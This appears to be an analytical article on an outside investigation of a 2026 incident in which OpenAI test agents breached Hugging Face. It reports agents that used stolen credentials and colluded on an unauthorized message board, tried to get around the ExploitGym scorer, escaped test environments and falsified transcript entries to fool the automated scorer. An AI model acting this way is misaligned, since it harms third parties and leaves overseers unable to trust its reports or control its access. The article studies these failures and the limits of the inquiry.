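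The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

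GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They noticed no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They could reduce this risk by having people and a model from another developer label a random sample of the same transcripts.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The first public explanation was that the agents wanted answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. In July, Fortune reported that they had searched Hugging Face's data sets for such answers, and The Decoder described the goal as stealing solutions. This explanation fits what Hugging Face could observe, since the agents were trying to reach private data sets that might contain material from similar tests.

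The investigators concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decides whether an agent has passed. They based this on the message board's history. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit them. OpenAI says it ran no such check, so the flags would have been accepted. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack was about how to get around the expected check.

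Messages and transcripts that Hugging Face didn't have provide strong evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, because an agent that already has the flag has no reason to steal it. The server logs alone barely change the odds between the two explanations, because an agent is about equally likely to download from a private data set whether it wants answers or clues about the scorer.

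However, "answers" can also mean worked solutions that use the intended vulnerability, and having the flag doesn't provide one. A stolen solution could have helped an agent pass an honest check. The investigators reply that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. That is persuasive for those agents, but not for any that still thought their task could be solved.

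To find out what individual agents wanted, the investigators had the model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could give each agent several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
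| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts do little to separate the explanations. When the model had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. An agent might also have wanted records of other attempts in order to learn how the scorer had treated them. That would support the second explanation, even though the label suggests the first.

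The agent that gained the deepest early access to Hugging Face and then helped coordinate the attack wrote that it might retrieve earlier agents' hidden logs for its "exact task", and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. It sounds as if the agent was looking for a solution at least as much as studying the scorer. METR cites it as an example of an agent that had only a general hope of finding something useful, and adds that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

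Individual agents may therefore have joined the project for reasons different from those that started it. The board's history is good evidence that the project grew out of efforts to deceive the scorer. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part, which suggests that the group's activity also mattered. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its justification for continuing. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not examine the effects of training.

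Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the result more cautiously, as the most common reason given in the agents' chains of thought. The transcripts can support this claim about what the agents wrote if the model labeled the reasons correctly. Concluding that the scorer motivated the agents also requires their chains of thought to reflect their actual reasons.

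The investigators' explanation would be weaker if the transcripts showed that agents that obtained private data mostly searched it for their own task and seldom for anything about scoring. It would also be weaker if agents that still considered their tasks solvable had joined as readily as those that didn't. The best test would be to rerun agents from just before they joined, giving some a full description of the scorer and others a worked solution. If the investigators are right, the description should reduce interest in Hugging Face more than the solution does. Because the main model has been deactivated, researchers could run this test only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have behaved differently.

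### Falsified transcripts

The investigators found clear evidence that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. This matters because readers normally trust a logged tool result to show what happened. The press figures are correct, but 7% is a minimum because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

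All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, which are unlikely to have distorted the account of the attack. The investigators can't exclude more extensive falsification, which would be harder to detect, but they consider it improbable, partly because they would have expected to also find some falsifications that were less crude but still detectable. A record outside the agent's reach would help more than tamper-evident logging alone, which would not have prevented the falsifications because the entries were already false when the system wrote them. Hugging Face's server logs could be such a record for the requests that reached it, but the investigators describe no systematic comparison of those logs with the transcripts.

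This problem affects the evidence about motive less, because that evidence comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. When agents gave a reason for falsifying tool results, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. These findings make it less likely that agents deliberately staged their reasoning, though a chain of thought can be unfaithful without the agent planning to deceive anyone.

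### Who decided what the investigators could see

In late July, METR had set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The access it received in August was much narrower:

| What METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps |
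| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI also set the period under review and agreed on seven questions for the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

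According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traces the behaviour that led to the break-in back to its own research environment more than two months earlier. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of agents escaping their test environments. The investigators could not examine most of this earlier activity, which affects the conclusion about motive. If agents cooperated in the same way when they did not suspect that their transcripts would be checked, worry about the scorer can explain why they turned to Hugging Face but not why they cooperated so readily.

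OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the published one, so many passages there are paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this because they can't compare the two versions.

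Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could edit out information, and the investigators need its goodwill to be invited back. Some also say the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't examine how the behaviour began. Defenders point out that OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data after they reported gaps. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from admitting outsiders influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

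The criticism is strongest on scope. The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete and published the weaknesses of their method, so there is good reason to trust their account of the week they studied, but they had no comparable way to check what happened outside that week. They also didn't see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication or verify its claims, such as that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident. OpenAI (2026) did ask outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the agents did on its own network and Hugging Face's. That check covers the agents' actions and their effects, so the dispute about motive still depends on the transcripts that OpenAI holds.
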